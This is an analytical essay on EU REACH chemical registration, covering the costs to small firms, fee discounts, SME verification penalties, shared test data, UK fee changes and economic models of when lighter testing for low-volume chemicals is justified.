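Small firms considered leaving the market before 2018. ECHA commissioned a study of these firms from two consultancies, RPA and Market Equity, whose *Final Segmentation Report* predicted that many registrants would have little experience of regulatory work. The Rose Sheet's *Never Mind IUCLID* reported that cost was the biggest obstacle and that firms were thinking about dropping products or reducing production to avoid registration. It is unknown how many did so. Nearly two years after the deadline, the European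 Commission was still inviting companies to contribute evidence to its *Study on the Impacts of the REACH 2018 registration deadline* (2020).

### Why makers withdrew substances

A company can stop making a substance because registration costs too much, because the substance is hazardous, or because it was going to stop anyway. Only the first reason supports the case for lighter duties at low volumes.

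CSES came closest to separating them. In its telephone survey, it asked 123 companies how they had responded to the cost of registration:

| Response | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Paid and changed nothing | 48% |
| Removed products that were no longer profitable | 14% |
| Raised prices | 13% |
| Changed production to reach a lower tonnage band or avoid registration | 9% |
| Decided not to register because of a substance's hazards | 8% |
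| Registered only as an intermediate | 5% |
| None of these | 3% |

Cost was a more common reason for withdrawal than hazard, cited by 14% of companies compared with 8%. A company that dropped one substance counts as much in these shares as one that dropped fifty. The two reasons also overlap. A hazardous substance needs more work on exposure and safe use, so a maker that cites hazard may really be avoiding the expense. And a maker may drop a product as unprofitable partly because customers have started to avoid it. In the same research, 39% of companies had received requests from customers to remove substances of very high concern, a REACH category for some of the most hazardous chemicals.

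Withdrawals caused by REACH registration are hard to separate from routine ones, because chemical companies regularly retire products and registration may only change the date. One supplier told CSES that it had withdrawn an ageing product and used the freed capacity for something else. In the online survey, 31% of companies reported that the 2013 deadline had led to the withdrawal of a substance they used or sold. CSES could not tell how many of those substances would have been withdrawn without REACH.

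Still, in its 2018 review, the European Commission described the products that companies dropped for economic reasons as mainly speciality chemicals with small tonnages and low profit margins, the kind it had worried about. It called registration costs the main driver of withdrawals. Among companies that make mixtures such as paints, 32% had lost a substance from a supplier, compared with 5% of end users. Companies commonly responded by finding another supplier, switching to a different substance or redesigning the product. Where another supplier was available, the substance had not left the market. The Commission found no evidence of major harm across the EU.

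That finding is limited because it rests largely on surveys about the 2013 deadline. The Commission also published it nearly three months before the low-volume deadline, when the companies with the least profitable substances had yet to decide whether to register them.

### How the Commission's first two premises hold up

The first premise was that testing and registration costs are largely fixed per substance. The survey supports this insofar as costs rose much less than volume. The median cost at over 1,000 tonnes was about three times the cost at 1–10 tonnes, while the volume was at least a hundred times greater. But costs within the lowest band ranged from €543 to €150,000, so an average cost is a poor guide to whether a particular maker needs relief.

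The second premise, that a maker withdraws a substance if registration costs more than the substance can earn, is true only as a tendency. Some makers did drop unprofitable low-volume products. Others had reason to keep a substance that could not cover its own registration cost, because it was part of a profitable package or an important customer needed it. The premise is even weaker for the market as a whole, since competitors may keep supplying a substance that one maker drops. Users are harmed most when a substance has only one maker and no good substitute, and none of the surveys counted such cases.

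Even a precise count of withdrawals would not show whether the relief at 1–10 tonnes was necessary, because companies decided with the relief already in place. The closest available comparison is the next band up, where the relief does not apply and companies paid a median of €45,000. At that price, the maker earning €4,000 a year would need more than 11 years to recover its costs instead of five. This suggests that the relief kept some substances on sale, but its effect depends on how many makers had similar profits.

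## What do fee reductions and cost sharing change for small firms?

Besides lightening data requirements, the EU makes registration cheaper by charging small firms lower fees and requiring companies that register the same substance to share their test results. Both measures cut a company's costs without removing any required tests, so regulators should receive the same evidence. The fee reductions save very little at low volumes. Sharing can save much more, but only if another company registers the same substance.

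### Fees by tonnage and firm size

Registrants pay a fee to ECHA, which helps to fund the agency. The current amounts are in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 340/2008* (2008), as amended in 2025. These are the fees per substance for a joint registration, in which companies file their hazard data together:

| Yearly volume | Large | Medium | Small | Micro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
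| 1–10 tonnes | €1,558 | €848 | €457 | €65 |
| 10–100 tonnes | €4,190 | €2,279 | €1,227 | €175 |
| 100–1,000 tonnes | €11,204 | €6,094 | €3,282 | €469 |
| Over 1,000 tonnes | €30,202 | €16,428 | €8,846 | €1,264 |

A company that files some of the hazard data separately pays about a third more. In the lowest band, the fee is then €2,078 for a large company and €87 for a micro-enterprise.

Because the fee depends on volume as well as firm size, a small firm can pay more than a multinational. In the earlier example, the multinational selling four tonnes of a specialist additive pays at most €1,558 to join a registration. The ten-person trading firm importing 2,000 tonnes of solvent pays €8,846, even after a 71% discount.

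The discounts have grown over time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2067* (2025) raised standard fees by 19.5% to catch up with inflation from 2021 to 2023, but left SME fees unchanged to protect those firms' competitiveness. Medium, small and micro firms now get discounts of 46%, 71% and 96%, up from about 35%, 65% and 95% (calculated back from the new amounts). In a draft of an earlier fee change, the Commission had also proposed cutting SME fees further because these firms had practical problems with registration.

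At 1–10 tonnes, a company of any size pays no fee if its dossier contains everything Annex VII requires. Makers of new substances must submit the full list, so they qualify automatically. The fee mainly affects older substances for which the law accepts physicochemical data alone, and the waiver gives their makers a small incentive to submit the rest.

The reward for submitting full data depends on the fee the company would otherwise owe. A large company saves €1,558 and a micro-enterprise saves €65. The German researchers estimated that testing at 1–10 tonnes costs €7,700 on average, though for a somewhat different list of tests. Nobody would commission toxicity tests to save €65, so the SME discount weakens the waiver's incentive most for the smallest firms.

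Fees are also a minor part of the total bill for low-volume chemicals, so a discount will rarely decide whether one stays on sale. The median company in the CSES survey paid €20,000 to register a substance at 1–10 tonnes. A large company's fee is about 8% of that, and a micro-enterprise's is 0.3%. For the maker of two tonnes in the earlier example, the €1,493 difference between the two fees equals about four and a half months' profit, whereas lighter data requirements saved it €70,650.

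The discount is worth more at high volumes. Above 1,000 tonnes, a micro-enterprise pays €28,938 less than a large company. The median total cost in the survey was €63,886. The largest savings therefore go to small firms with high-volume products, which can spread fixed costs over the most sales.

### How ECHA checks a firm's size

An SME has fewer than 250 staff, and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. It is difficult to decide which staff and finances to count, because ECHA also includes all those of linked companies, such as majority-owned subsidiaries, and a proportional share for partner companies, in which the stake is smaller.

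In *Marchi Industriale v ECHA*, the General Court (2016), which hears cases against EU bodies, described how ECHA had reclassified Marchi, an Italian firm, from medium to large. Marchi owned just under half of Essemar and the Esseco Group owned the rest, so ECHA counted almost half of Esseco's staff and finances towards Marchi's size. Marchi objected that it had no direct or indirect relationship with Esseco.

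For now, companies declare their own size when they file, and ECHA checks some of the declarations afterwards. The European Parliament's *2017 discharge* (2018) cites a finding by the EU's Court of Auditors that more than half of the supposed SMEs that ECHA checked had declared the wrong size. The auditors blamed the complex definition of an SME and the financial incentive to understate size. The error rate among all SME registrants could be lower, because ECHA gave priority to firms with many registrations in the highest tonnage band, where the most money was at stake.

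A company that cannot prove its size owes the rest of the full fee plus an administrative charge. In 2013 the charge was fixed at €19,900 for a large company, €13,900 for a medium one and €7,960 for a small one. Leone La Ferla, for example, had registered two substances as a small enterprise and paid €9,300 for each. When it failed to supply information about a company linked to one of its partners, ECHA treated it as large, and it had to pay another €27,900 in fees and the €19,900 charge. The General Court (2016) dismissed its challenge in *Leone La Ferla v ECHA*.

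A fixed charge is much harsher when the company has saved little. A large company that claimed to be a micro-enterprise for one joint registration at 1–10 tonnes would save €1,493 at today's fees, so a charge of €19,900 would be 13 times its gain. In October 2014, in *Spraylat v ECHA*, the General Court annulled a charge on a large company that had declared itself small. ECHA, in its account in Nexreg's *Administrative Charge*, took the ruling to mean that the charge had to be proportionate to the fees avoided and could not depend only on the agency's workload. The ruling also delayed invoices, which was one reason ECHA collected about €1.8 million less than forecast from charges and top-up fees that year.

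ECHA's *Verification of fee reductions* (2015) announced that the charge would be 2.5 times the company's gain, capped at the old fixed amounts. In *EDF Toruń v ECHA*, the General Court (2017) accepted this multiple as proportionate and held that ECHA did not have to prove intent to mislead. CIRS Group's *ECHA Updates Fee Structure for Administrative Penalties Affecting SMEs* reports a later scale that kept the amounts and halved the charge for companies that promptly correct a mistake.

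How well this deters false claims depends on how many ECHA catches. Suppose a false claim saves a company G euros, and ECHA catches it with probability p. The company then pays back G plus a charge of K. On average, the false claim still pays if

p < G / (G + K).

If the charge is 2.5 times the gain, ECHA has to catch at least 29% of false claims to make them unprofitable. Under the old fixed charge, a detection rate of 7% would have been enough for the large company posing as a micro-enterprise at 1–10 tonnes. Above 1,000 tonnes, the same false claim saves €28,938, but the charge is capped at €19,900, so ECHA would need to catch 59% of such claims. Unless member states add their own fines, the charge is therefore weakest where the discount is largest, which gave ECHA good reason to check those companies first.

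ECHA also has to collect the money. At the end of 2017, companies owed €4.7 million, including €3.2 million in overdue administrative charges, and the agency had no legal tools of its own to enforce payment. In one German case, a company ignored an invoice for €9,950 and two reminders. The lawsuit began in May 2019, and the German court referred questions to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in September 2024, according to Gesetze Bayern, Bavaria's legal database.

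From 5 February 2027, companies will have to prove their size before they file. The European Commission said that the old system was needed to handle the rush of registrations before each deadline, but that checking old declarations took too much work. A company will apply at least two months in advance, and ECHA will normally decide within two months of receiving all the documents. For three years, the decision will cover everything the company files with the agency. ECHA may charge companies whose applications it rejects.

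This removes most of the opportunity for false claims but adds work for honest firms, which will have to document their headcount, turnover and balance sheet, including those of linked and partner companies (Moseley, 2026, *European Commission Changes To SME Verification Coming In 2027*). A medium-sized firm with a single low-volume substance would do this to save €710, and some may decide that the saving is not worth the work.

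### Britain's flat fee

Great Britain has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU, with the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in ECHA's role. In April 2025 it stopped basing fees on tonnage. Under the UK Government's *The REACH Fees and Charges (Amendment of Commission Regulation (EC) No 340/2008)* (2025), a large company pays £2,222 per registration, whether it files jointly or alone. Medium, small and micro firms pay £740, £399 and £57.

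The standard fee rose by 46–95% at 1–10 tonnes and fell by 27–92% in the higher bands. SMEs avoided the increase. Their fee for filing alone at 1–10 tonnes fell by about a quarter, and their fees for larger volumes fell by at least 63%. In *Regulatory fees for British chemicals sector slashed* (2025), the UK Government said that 92% of firms would pay less to register and that it expected the whole package of fee changes to save businesses £40 million over six years.

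In the same announcement, the government said the new charges would ensure that "businesses pay for what they get". Britain still reduces the fee for small firms but no longer does so for small volumes. A flat fee fits the government's aim if every dossier takes HSE about the same amount of work, although dossiers for larger volumes contain many more studies. It fits much less well with the Commission's earlier concern about cost per tonne, because a large company pays £2.22 per kilogram on one tonne and about 0.2p per kilogram on 1,000 tonnes.

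Even so, the increase is at most about £1,100 per registration. That might change a company's decision about a product that barely makes money, but companies that have to buy or produce test data pay much more for it.

### How companies share test data

REACH is meant to produce one set of hazard data per substance, however many companies sell it. A company new to a substance first sends an inquiry to ECHA, which puts it in touch with companies that have already registered that substance. ECHA concluded 5,491 inquiries in 2024, more than the 4,800 it had expected, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Publishes 2024 Annual Work Report* (2025).

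The companies then check that they are selling the same substance, since different impurities can mean different hazards. One of them, the lead registrant, files the hazard classification, the study summaries and any testing proposals for the group. The others file their own company details, volumes and uses. To rely on the shared data, each buys a letter of access, which normally gives it the right to refer to the studies in its own registration, but not ownership of them.

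REACH requires companies to divide the costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. Each pays only for the data that its own tonnage band requires. A further EU regulation from 2016 requires them to itemise the cost of each study and of running the group, and to agree how to reimburse earlier members when new ones join. If they cannot agree on how to divide the costs, they pay equal shares. With equal shares, a company's bill for data is

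Σ Cⱼ / nⱼ,

where Cⱼ is the cost of a study that the company needs, nⱼ is the number of companies that need it, and the sum covers all the studies on its list.

Suppose five companies register the same substance, three at 1–10 tonnes and two at 10–100 tonnes. On the German averages, the tests for the lower band cost €7,700 and the higher band adds €65,400. All five companies split the €7,700 and pay €1,540 each. The two higher-volume sellers also split the €65,400, which brings their bills to €34,240 each. Each low-volume seller saves €6,160 compared with testing alone, about four times the largest fee discount in its band. If another low-volume seller joins, each company's share of the basic tests falls to €1,283 and each earlier member gets €257 back.

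The cost-sharing rules give small firms no discount. Each company pays in proportion to the data it needs, regardless of what it earns, so a micro-enterprise selling one tonne and a multinational selling nine pay the same share unless the group agrees otherwise.

Twelve years after a company submits a study summary in a registration, others can use it in their own registrations for free. Summaries filed for the 2010 and 2013 deadlines have passed that age. Those filed for the 2018 deadline, which covered the lowest volumes, will reach it in 2030. Until then, a newcomer generally has to buy access from companies that may also be its competitors.

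A newcomer needs the data to register, and REACH doesn't let it avoid paying for access by repeating an existing animal study. This gives the data's owners some power over the newcomer. If talks fail, the newcomer can ask ECHA for permission to refer to the studies. It must show that it has paid a share of the cost, and the owner can sue in a national court for anything still owed. These rules stop an owner from blocking a rival indefinitely, but negotiations and disputes take time, and a small firm may have no income from other products in the meantime.

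About 70% of the companies in ECHA's *Survey of 2013 SME registrants* had no difficulty with how their data-sharing group was run. The groups usually had more than ten members, worked in English and relied heavily on consultants, which added to the expense. But these firms registered for the 2013 deadline, which covered 100–1,000 tonnes. Groups for low-volume chemicals may be smaller, with fewer companies to share the studies and paperwork. The 2018 wave, which covered 1–100 tonnes, averaged only about three registrations per substance.

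Cost sharing does not help a company that is the only maker of a substance. If only one company in Europe makes a particular textile dye, it has to pay for all the tests itself, and if it withdraws the dye, its customers have no other supplier. The same limit would apply to a newly trained AI model, which usually has only one developer.

### What Britain would have paid for EU data

When Britain set up its own chemicals register, companies had to submit data to HSE that industry had already submitted to ECHA. Groups of EU companies owned much of this data, so British firms faced paying for access. In *UK REACH Alternative Transitional Registration Model (ATRm)* (2024), Britain's environment department, Defra, estimated the cost at about £2 billion by 2030, with a range of £1.3 billion to £3.5 billion. Defra warned that some companies might raise prices or decide not to register.

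Britain's version of the law also left out the EU's formal data-sharing groups, because they had expired by the time Britain copied it. Defra proposed creating similar "substance groups", partly to reduce the risk of anti-competitive behaviour.

The department's updated estimate was £2.17 billion, an average of £103,000 for each of 21,000 substances. The flat fee of £2,222 is about 2% of that average, and the £40 million that businesses were due to save on fees is about 2% of the total. About 27% of the total was for work that companies would have to do even if they didn't buy the studies, such as preparing dossiers, which leaves about £1.6 billion for data.

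Very little of this money would have paid for new tests. British firms would mainly have bought permission to use existing studies, so their payments would have been income for the studies' owners. The central estimate counts each substance only once. Defra's high-cost scenario allowed for several companies registering the same substance and paying separately, which raised the total considerably.

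In May 2024 the government proposed to require less data. For substances already on the market, companies would submit the hazard classification without the studies behind it. Above 10 tonnes, they would also submit the exposure levels below which no harm should occur. In exchange, they would have to provide better information on how people in Britain use the substance and come into contact with it. Defra estimated the net saving at 71%.

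This looks like the Commission's relief for low-volume chemicals, but the justification is different. Defra argued that a second copy of the same studies would not change anyone's conclusion about a substance's hazards, and much of the information was already public. It acknowledged that HSE might sometimes need more detail, for instance when a test result was borderline, so HSE would gain a power to demand the missing data. For its cost estimate, Defra assumed that HSE would use this power for 21 substances a year, or 0.1% of the total.

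Chemical companies had asked for more, namely a permanent exemption that would leave HSE to look up hazards in public databases and request anything else it needed. The government rejected this because it would have made the regulator, rather than industry, responsible for showing that chemicals were safe. It also kept the full data requirements for new substances, because otherwise nobody would have the data. The proposed saving was possible only because companies registering in the EU had already paid for the evidence.

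## When does a high cost justify asking for less evidence?

A high testing cost is a good reason to ask for less evidence if it exceeds the harm the test would prevent. A maker's low income is a weaker reason. It determines whether the maker would pay for the test or withdraw the product, but someone else may be able to pay, and for some products withdrawal is the best outcome.

### A model of the choice

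Suppose a regulator has to decide what to do about one untested product. V is the product's value to its maker and users over its remaining time on sale, before subtracting any harm. C is the cost of testing, p is the probability that the product is seriously hazardous, and H is the harm it causes if it is. Test results avert a share e of that harm, because people then handle the product more safely or stop using it. On average, society gets:

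- V − pH if the regulator exempts the product from testing
- V − C − (1 − e)pH if someone tests it
- 0 if the maker withdraws it

Subtracting the value of exemption from the value of testing leaves epH − C. Testing is therefore better than exemption when

e × p × H > C.

V, which includes the maker's profit, cancels out because the product stays on sale either way. Profit matters only if testing would cost more than the maker expects to earn, because the maker will then withdraw the product. When the European Commission complained in 2001 that sales of low-volume substances did not compensate for extensive testing, it was comparing C with income, which is not in the inequality.

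Take a product with V = €100,000, of which €10,000 is the maker's profit. Testing costs €20,000, the chance of a serious hazard is 1%, and test results would avert 80% of the harm. The best choice depends on how bad the harm would be:

| Harm if hazardous | Exempt | Test | Withdraw | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | €90,000 | €78,000 | €0 | Exempt |
| €5 million | €50,000 | €70,000 | €0 | Test, with a subsidy |
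| €50 million | −€400,000 | −€20,000 | €0 | Withdraw |

At €1 million, the test would avert only €8,000 of harm on average, so it is not worth its €20,000 cost, even for a maker that could easily afford it. This maker would withdraw instead, and society would lose the full €90,000.

At €5 million, the €20,000 test would avert €40,000 of harm, but the maker still cannot recover the test's cost. A subsidy of slightly over €10,000 would be enough to keep the product on sale. Users gain up to €90,000 from the product, so they could provide this money instead of taxpayers by paying a higher price, if the maker knew how much they needed the product.

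At €50 million, the harm that testing would not prevent averages €100,000, as much as the product is worth. A testing bill that drives this product off the market does some good, but only by accident, because a maker with a profit of €30,000 would pay the bill and keep selling. To stop those sales, the regulator would need a ban.

With the other numbers unchanged, exemption is best below €2.5 million of harm, testing is best from €2.5 million to €40 million, and withdrawal is best above that. If nobody will subsidise the test, the regulator can only choose between exemption and withdrawal, and exemption is better up to €10 million. Cost proportionality is therefore justified as a second-best policy between €2.5 million and €10 million, where the test would be worth its cost but demanding it would lose a product that does more good than harm. Above €10 million, exemption is the worst of the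 three choices, however little the maker earns.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats p as known, but regulators have to guess it from similar products. When they are unsure, a first check before the full test can be worth more than it costs. Suppose the 1% is an average, with half of all products having a 0.1% chance of being hazardous and the other half a 1.9% chance. With H at €5 million, testing every product yields an average of €70,000. If a €1,000 computer model could tell the two groups apart, the regulator could exempt the safer half and test the rest, which would yield €77,000. Annex III of REACH is meant to work like this for older low-volume substances.

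In the model, a 1% chance of losing €5 million also counts the same as a certain loss of €50,000. That is reasonable when a regulator makes many such decisions and can correct its mistakes. But if a substance persists in groundwater for decades, a later test cannot undo the contamination allowed by an exemption granted today. This is a reason to test even when epH is somewhat below C.

H includes harm to third parties, but the model lets a gain to one person cancel out an injury to another, which matters when small firms get lighter rules. Finkel, who had run health rulemaking at OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, told Congress in *The Regulatory Flexibility Act Improvements Hearing* (2011) that such rules work best when harm is proportional to size and spreads evenly. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it. Cutting emissions from 100-ton sources by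 90% and from one-ton sources by 50% is therefore better for the climate than cutting everything by 80%, as long as there are no more than 33 small sources for every large one. It can also be cheaper for small firms. But people living near a small source of mercury gain nothing when a large plant elsewhere cleans up.

Finally, a test can produce knowledge useful for other products. At €1 million of harm, the €20,000 test averts only €8,000. If the result also averted €8,000 of harm from each of two similar substances, the total would be €24,000 and the test would be worth running, but no single maker would have a reason to pay for it. Even a result that shows no hazard can help people choose a safe substitute later, though the model does not include this benefit.

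### Should small firms have lighter rules?

Economists call lighter requirements for smaller firms "regulatory tiering". In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) modelled a regulator that taxes firms for the harm they cause, where collecting the tax costs both the firm and the regulator money. These costs can make it wasteful to tax a firm that causes little harm. But Brock and Evans warned that tiering can keep inefficient small firms in business and encourage larger ones to shrink.

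The fullest case for exemptions comes from the legal scholar Steven Bradford. In 2004 Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?*, argued that the cost of complying with a rule almost always has a fixed part, such as the time a firm spends finding out what the rule requires. The benefit usually rises with the amount of activity that the rule covers. If FC is the fixed cost, a the additional cost per unit of size and b the benefit per unit, regulation costs more than it is worth when

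FC + a × size > b × size, or size < FC / (b − a).

Suppose a test costs €20,000 regardless of volume and averts €5,000 of harm for every tonne sold. Exempting sales below four tonnes is then efficient, because the test would cost more than the harm it averts. For a substance ten times as harmful, the efficient exemption covers only sales below 0.4 tonnes. A single tonnage threshold therefore suits only substances with similar hazards and uses.

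Bradford added that size should be measured by something the rule's benefits depend on, such as hours worked for a minimum wage or the amount discharged for a pollution limit. A proxy is acceptable if it tracks that measure closely. This gives some support to using tonnage, which is a rough guide to exposure, but little to exemptions based on headcount, because a chemical does not become safer when a smaller company sells it.

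In 1998, Richard Pierce, another legal scholar, argued against special treatment of small firms. According to Bradford, Pierce thought small firms cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. Pierce also argued that a rule is worth having if its benefits exceed its costs, and that otherwise nobody should have to follow it. Bradford replied that a good rule can be improved by exempting the cases where its costs exceed its benefits.

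Bradford gave a mathematical reply to the claim that small firms cause more harm for their size. If they do, the benefit of regulation rises steeply with size at first and then more slowly, for example in proportion to the square root of size. Suppose the same €20,000 test prevents €20,000 of harm at one tonne and €80,000 at 16 tonnes. The efficient exemption then ends at one tonne instead of four, but it does not disappear, because the benefit still approaches zero at very small sizes while the cost of the test stays fixed. This argument works only if harm shrinks towards zero with whatever the law uses to measure size. It may not if the law measures staff or revenue, because a few people can sell a highly toxic product or release an AI model that millions of others download.

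Some evidence supports Pierce's view of small firms. Finkel cited a 2006 RAND study that found fatality rates eight times higher in very small workplaces than in larger ones in the same industry. Legal Planet's *Environmental Law's Antitrust Paradox* (2021) gives the example of dry cleaners, a common source of toxic pollution, and suggests that a few national chains might be better for the environment than tens of thousands of small shops. But small firms may cause more harm partly because regulators exempt or rarely inspect them.

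Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, pointed out that fines and lawsuits deter small firms less, because these firms often cannot pay for the harm they cause and have less of a reputation to lose. Economists usually treat this as a reason to regulate firms in advance, yet small firms are often exempt from such regulation.

Bradford argued that a regulator should not exempt a firm merely because compliance would bankrupt it. If regulating the firm does more good than it costs, keeping it open without regulation leaves society worse off. The regulator should also consider the cheapest way to respond to the rule, which may be to close or merge. Suppose five small firms would each pay 100 to comply with a rule that yields a benefit of 90 per firm. An exemption seems justified unless the firms could merge at a cost of 50 and then comply for 350 in total, in which case the rule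 would cost 400 and yield 450. Chemical companies that share test data under REACH can get much of this saving without merging.

Exempting small firms can still be better than weakening a rule for everyone. In 2006 OSHA limited workers' exposure to hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer, to 5 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Finkel put the remaining risk at about 3 in 100 over a working life. OSHA rejected a limit of 1 microgram because some firms would have had to spend up to 2.7% of their revenue to meet it. More than three-quarters of firms already met that limit. The worst-affected group was 2,630 electroplating shops, almost all of them small, out of more than 558,000 affected workplaces and other entities. Finkel argued that a separate limit for small businesses would have saved many more lives at almost no extra cost.

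### Firms that stay below the line

Exemptions also change how firms behave. *Public Interest Comment on Laws and Regulations That Raise Barriers to Competition* (Sullivan, 2025) reviews evidence that unusually many firms are just below the size at which they would lose regulatory relief. US public companies cluster below market-value thresholds, and researchers have found similar patterns around labour-law thresholds in Italy and France. In France, where many labour rules start at 50 employees, firms near the threshold also innovate less. Some companies in the CSES survey also changed production because of REACH's tonnage thresholds.

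Staying small to escape regulation is not always bad for society. In Kaplow's model, regulation reduces the harm from each unit of output but does not eliminate it. Suppose a regulated firm sells 12 tonnes and causes €2,000 of harm per tonne, or €24,000 in total. It then cuts its sales to nine tonnes to escape regulation. Total harm rises to €27,000 if the harm per tonne increases to €3,000, but falls to €22,500 if it increases only to €2,500.

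This helps explain Kaplow's surprising result that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption threshold. A firm that shrinks when the threshold rises slightly was already almost indifferent between complying and shrinking, because the money it saves on compliance is offset by the profit it loses by selling less. The remaining effect is on everyone else, and it can be good or bad.

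It is hard to tell how much regulation burdens small firms. Bradford cited an estimate that US firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee complying with federal rules in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. Sullivan described newer research by Trebbi and Zhang, who measured the share of labour costs that goes to regulatory tasks. That share rises with firm size up to about 500 employees, where it is 40–50% higher than in the smallest firms, and then falls. The two studies measure different things, and exemptions distort comparisons between small and large firms because small firms often have fewer rules to follow.

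Sullivan concluded that regulators should phase out relief more slowly as firms grow. That would help at REACH's 10-tonne threshold, where registration costs jump. Regulators could also make compliance cheaper. *Regulation and small business*, a survey by Douglas and Land Pejoska for the Australian Treasury, found that doing so typically raises the net benefit of regulation, partly because more firms then comply.

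### Why makers may not want to know

The decision model assumes that somebody wants the test result. Hansson and Rudén's *Improving the incentives for toxicity testing* (2003) concluded that the EU's rules for classifying and labelling chemicals discouraged companies from testing. It proposed letting new information lead to a less strict classification, which implies that a company had little to gain from a reassuring result. The company could also lose customers if the result was alarming.

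If the harm is €5 million, testing is worth €20,000 more to society than exemption. But a voluntary test costs the maker €20,000 and will most likely change nothing, so even a maker with ample profits would have no commercial reason to run it.

Hansson and Rudén also proposed a new danger class for untested substances, with a question mark as its warning symbol. Makers would then lose sales by not testing. This would help most with profitable products. A maker that earns €10,000 from a product can lose no more than that by leaving it untested, so it would still not spend €20,000 to test it. But its customers would see that nobody had tested the substance, and some might offer to share the cost.

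### What a test result is worth

Value-of-information analysis is a more detailed version of the comparison between epH and C. The analyst works out what a regulator would decide with and without the test, and how much the test would improve the decision on average. A test that could not change any decision has no value, even if it is cheap and accurate.

An early analysis, *Information value of the rodent bioassay* (Lave, Ennever and Rosenkranz, 1988), compared lifetime cancer tests of chemicals in rodents with no testing. It allowed for both missed carcinogens and false alarms, and found that testing was not cost-effective for most chemicals. The simple model above ignores false alarms, which can be expensive. If a quarter of harmless products test positive and the regulator bans them, the bans cost an average of €24,750 per product tested at V = €100,000. This is more than the €20,000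 advantage that testing has over exemption at €5 million of harm.

The time a test takes also matters, because people remain exposed while the regulator waits for results. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares a $5,000 test that takes one year with a more precise $5 million test that takes five. In its main example, 350 million people are exposed to a possibly deadly chemical about which little is known, and a regulator weighs the cost of reducing exposure against the lives saved over 20 years. If the results were available immediately, the cheap test would be worth $9.8 billion and the expensive one $11.3 billion. The delay reduces these values by $2.9 billion and $13.5 billion respectively, so the cheap test is still worth about $7 billion, but the expensive one leaves society $2.3 billion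 worse off than deciding without it.

Much of that loss comes from assuming that the regulator does nothing until the results arrive. If it reduced exposure provisionally and adjusted the controls later, the slow test would look better. A different regulator might act only when it is nearly certain that the risk exceeds a target. For this regulator, the cheap test still has the higher net benefit in the main example, at $28.9 billion against $23.1 billion. But when exposure is also uncertain, the cheap test almost never provides the certainty the regulator needs, and its net benefit is $20 million, compared with $6.2 billion for the expensive test.

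With so many people exposed, even $5 million is a small part of the calculation, but the cost of the test matters much more for a chemical that reaches fewer people. In a variant where regulators already know more about the chemical, Hagiwara and colleagues valued the cheap test at $646 million and the expensive one at $701 million after allowing for delay, or about $1.85 and $2.00 per person. If the cost of controlling exposure also shrinks in proportion to the number of people exposed, neither test is worth its price below about 2,700 people. The cheap test is best from there to about 32 million people, and the expensive one is best above that. Workers who handle a chemical every day usually have much higher exposure than the general public, so testing would pay off with far fewer of them exposed.

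The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has applied this framework to a real choice between tests. In *EPA Value of Information Report*, Devito, Harrill and colleagues (2024) compared the traditional two-year rodent study with the agency's new five-day animal study, which looks for changes in gene activity. According to EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP*, the new method takes less than a year in total and was the better choice in most scenarios. EPA was evaluating its own test with its own framework. Still, the result suggests that regulators who find a test too expensive should look for a cheaper one before giving up on testing.

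A cheaper test also lets a regulator examine more chemicals with the same budget. *A Framework that Considers the Impacts of Time, Cost, and Uncertainty* (2021) found that a fivefold cut in cost consistently made testing five times as cost-effective. When the regulator needed answers soon, a fivefold cut in duration improved cost-effectiveness many times more than the cut in cost did.

A regulator with a limited budget also has to decide which chemicals to test first. Gabbert and Weikard (2010), in *A theory of chemicals regulation and testing*, proposed ranking them by "urgency to test", based on how much society can expect to gain when regulators act on the results. Such a ranking could put a two-tonne ingredient of a household spray ahead of a 2,000-tonne intermediate that never leaves sealed equipment, whereas REACH's tonnage bands put them in the opposite order. But to rank chemicals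 this way, regulators need at least a rough estimate of hazard and exposure for every untested substance.

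## What hazards go unseen when low-volume chemicals are tested less?

REACH does not normally require companies to find out whether a chemical at 1–10 tonnes a year harms fertility, damages organs over months of exposure or causes cancer without mutating genes. This casts serious doubt on the Commission's fourth premise, that requiring less data at low volumes does not reduce protection. The size of the reduction is uncertain because nobody knows how many low-volume chemicals have such effects. But in 2020 the Commission estimated the cost of one part of the missing evidence, safety reports on low-volume chemicals that companies already classify as carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic to reproduction (CMR), and concluded that the reports would be worth the cost.

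### Why tonnage is a weak guide to harm

The harm a chemical does each year is roughly

Q × f × t.

Here Q is the number of kilograms sold, f is the share that ends up in people's bodies, and t is the harm per kilogram they take in. Tonnage measures only Q. Recital 34 of REACH treats it as a sign of exposure, which is Q × f, and that is reasonable on average if f is similar for most substances. But f can vary enormously. Suppose companies sell 5 tonnes of a household spray ingredient, and people breathe in 1% of it. Suppose they also sell 2,000 tonnes of an intermediate that is used in sealed equipment, and only a millionth of it escapes and is taken in by workers. People then take in 50 kilograms of the spray ingredient and 2 kilograms of the intermediate, although 400 times as much of the intermediate is sold.

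Tonnage doesn't indicate how toxic a chemical is, because a molecule is equally toxic however much of it a company sells. Some chemicals may even sell in small amounts because they are so potent that customers need very little.

REACH also counts tonnage per company, which makes tonnage a worse guide to exposure. The European Commission's *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020) lists one CMR substance with 188 registrants in the 1–10 tonne band. Its official number is that of ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas used to make detergents and antifreeze. Together, the 188 companies could bring in 188 to 1,880 tonnes a year without any of them owing a safety report. But many of them may be importing polymers made from ethylene oxide, since polymer importers often have to register the monomers. If so, hardly any of the gas would reach anyone, and the tonnage would exaggerate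 the exposure.

### What the lowest data set can detect

The standard tests at 1–10 tonnes mostly look for immediate effects:

| Type of harm | Standard evidence at 1–10 tonnes | Volume at which REACH first asks for a direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy | Mainly in vitro tests | 1 tonne |
| Poisoning by a single dose | Animal test by mouth | 1 tonne |
| Gene mutations | Test in bacteria | 1 tonne |
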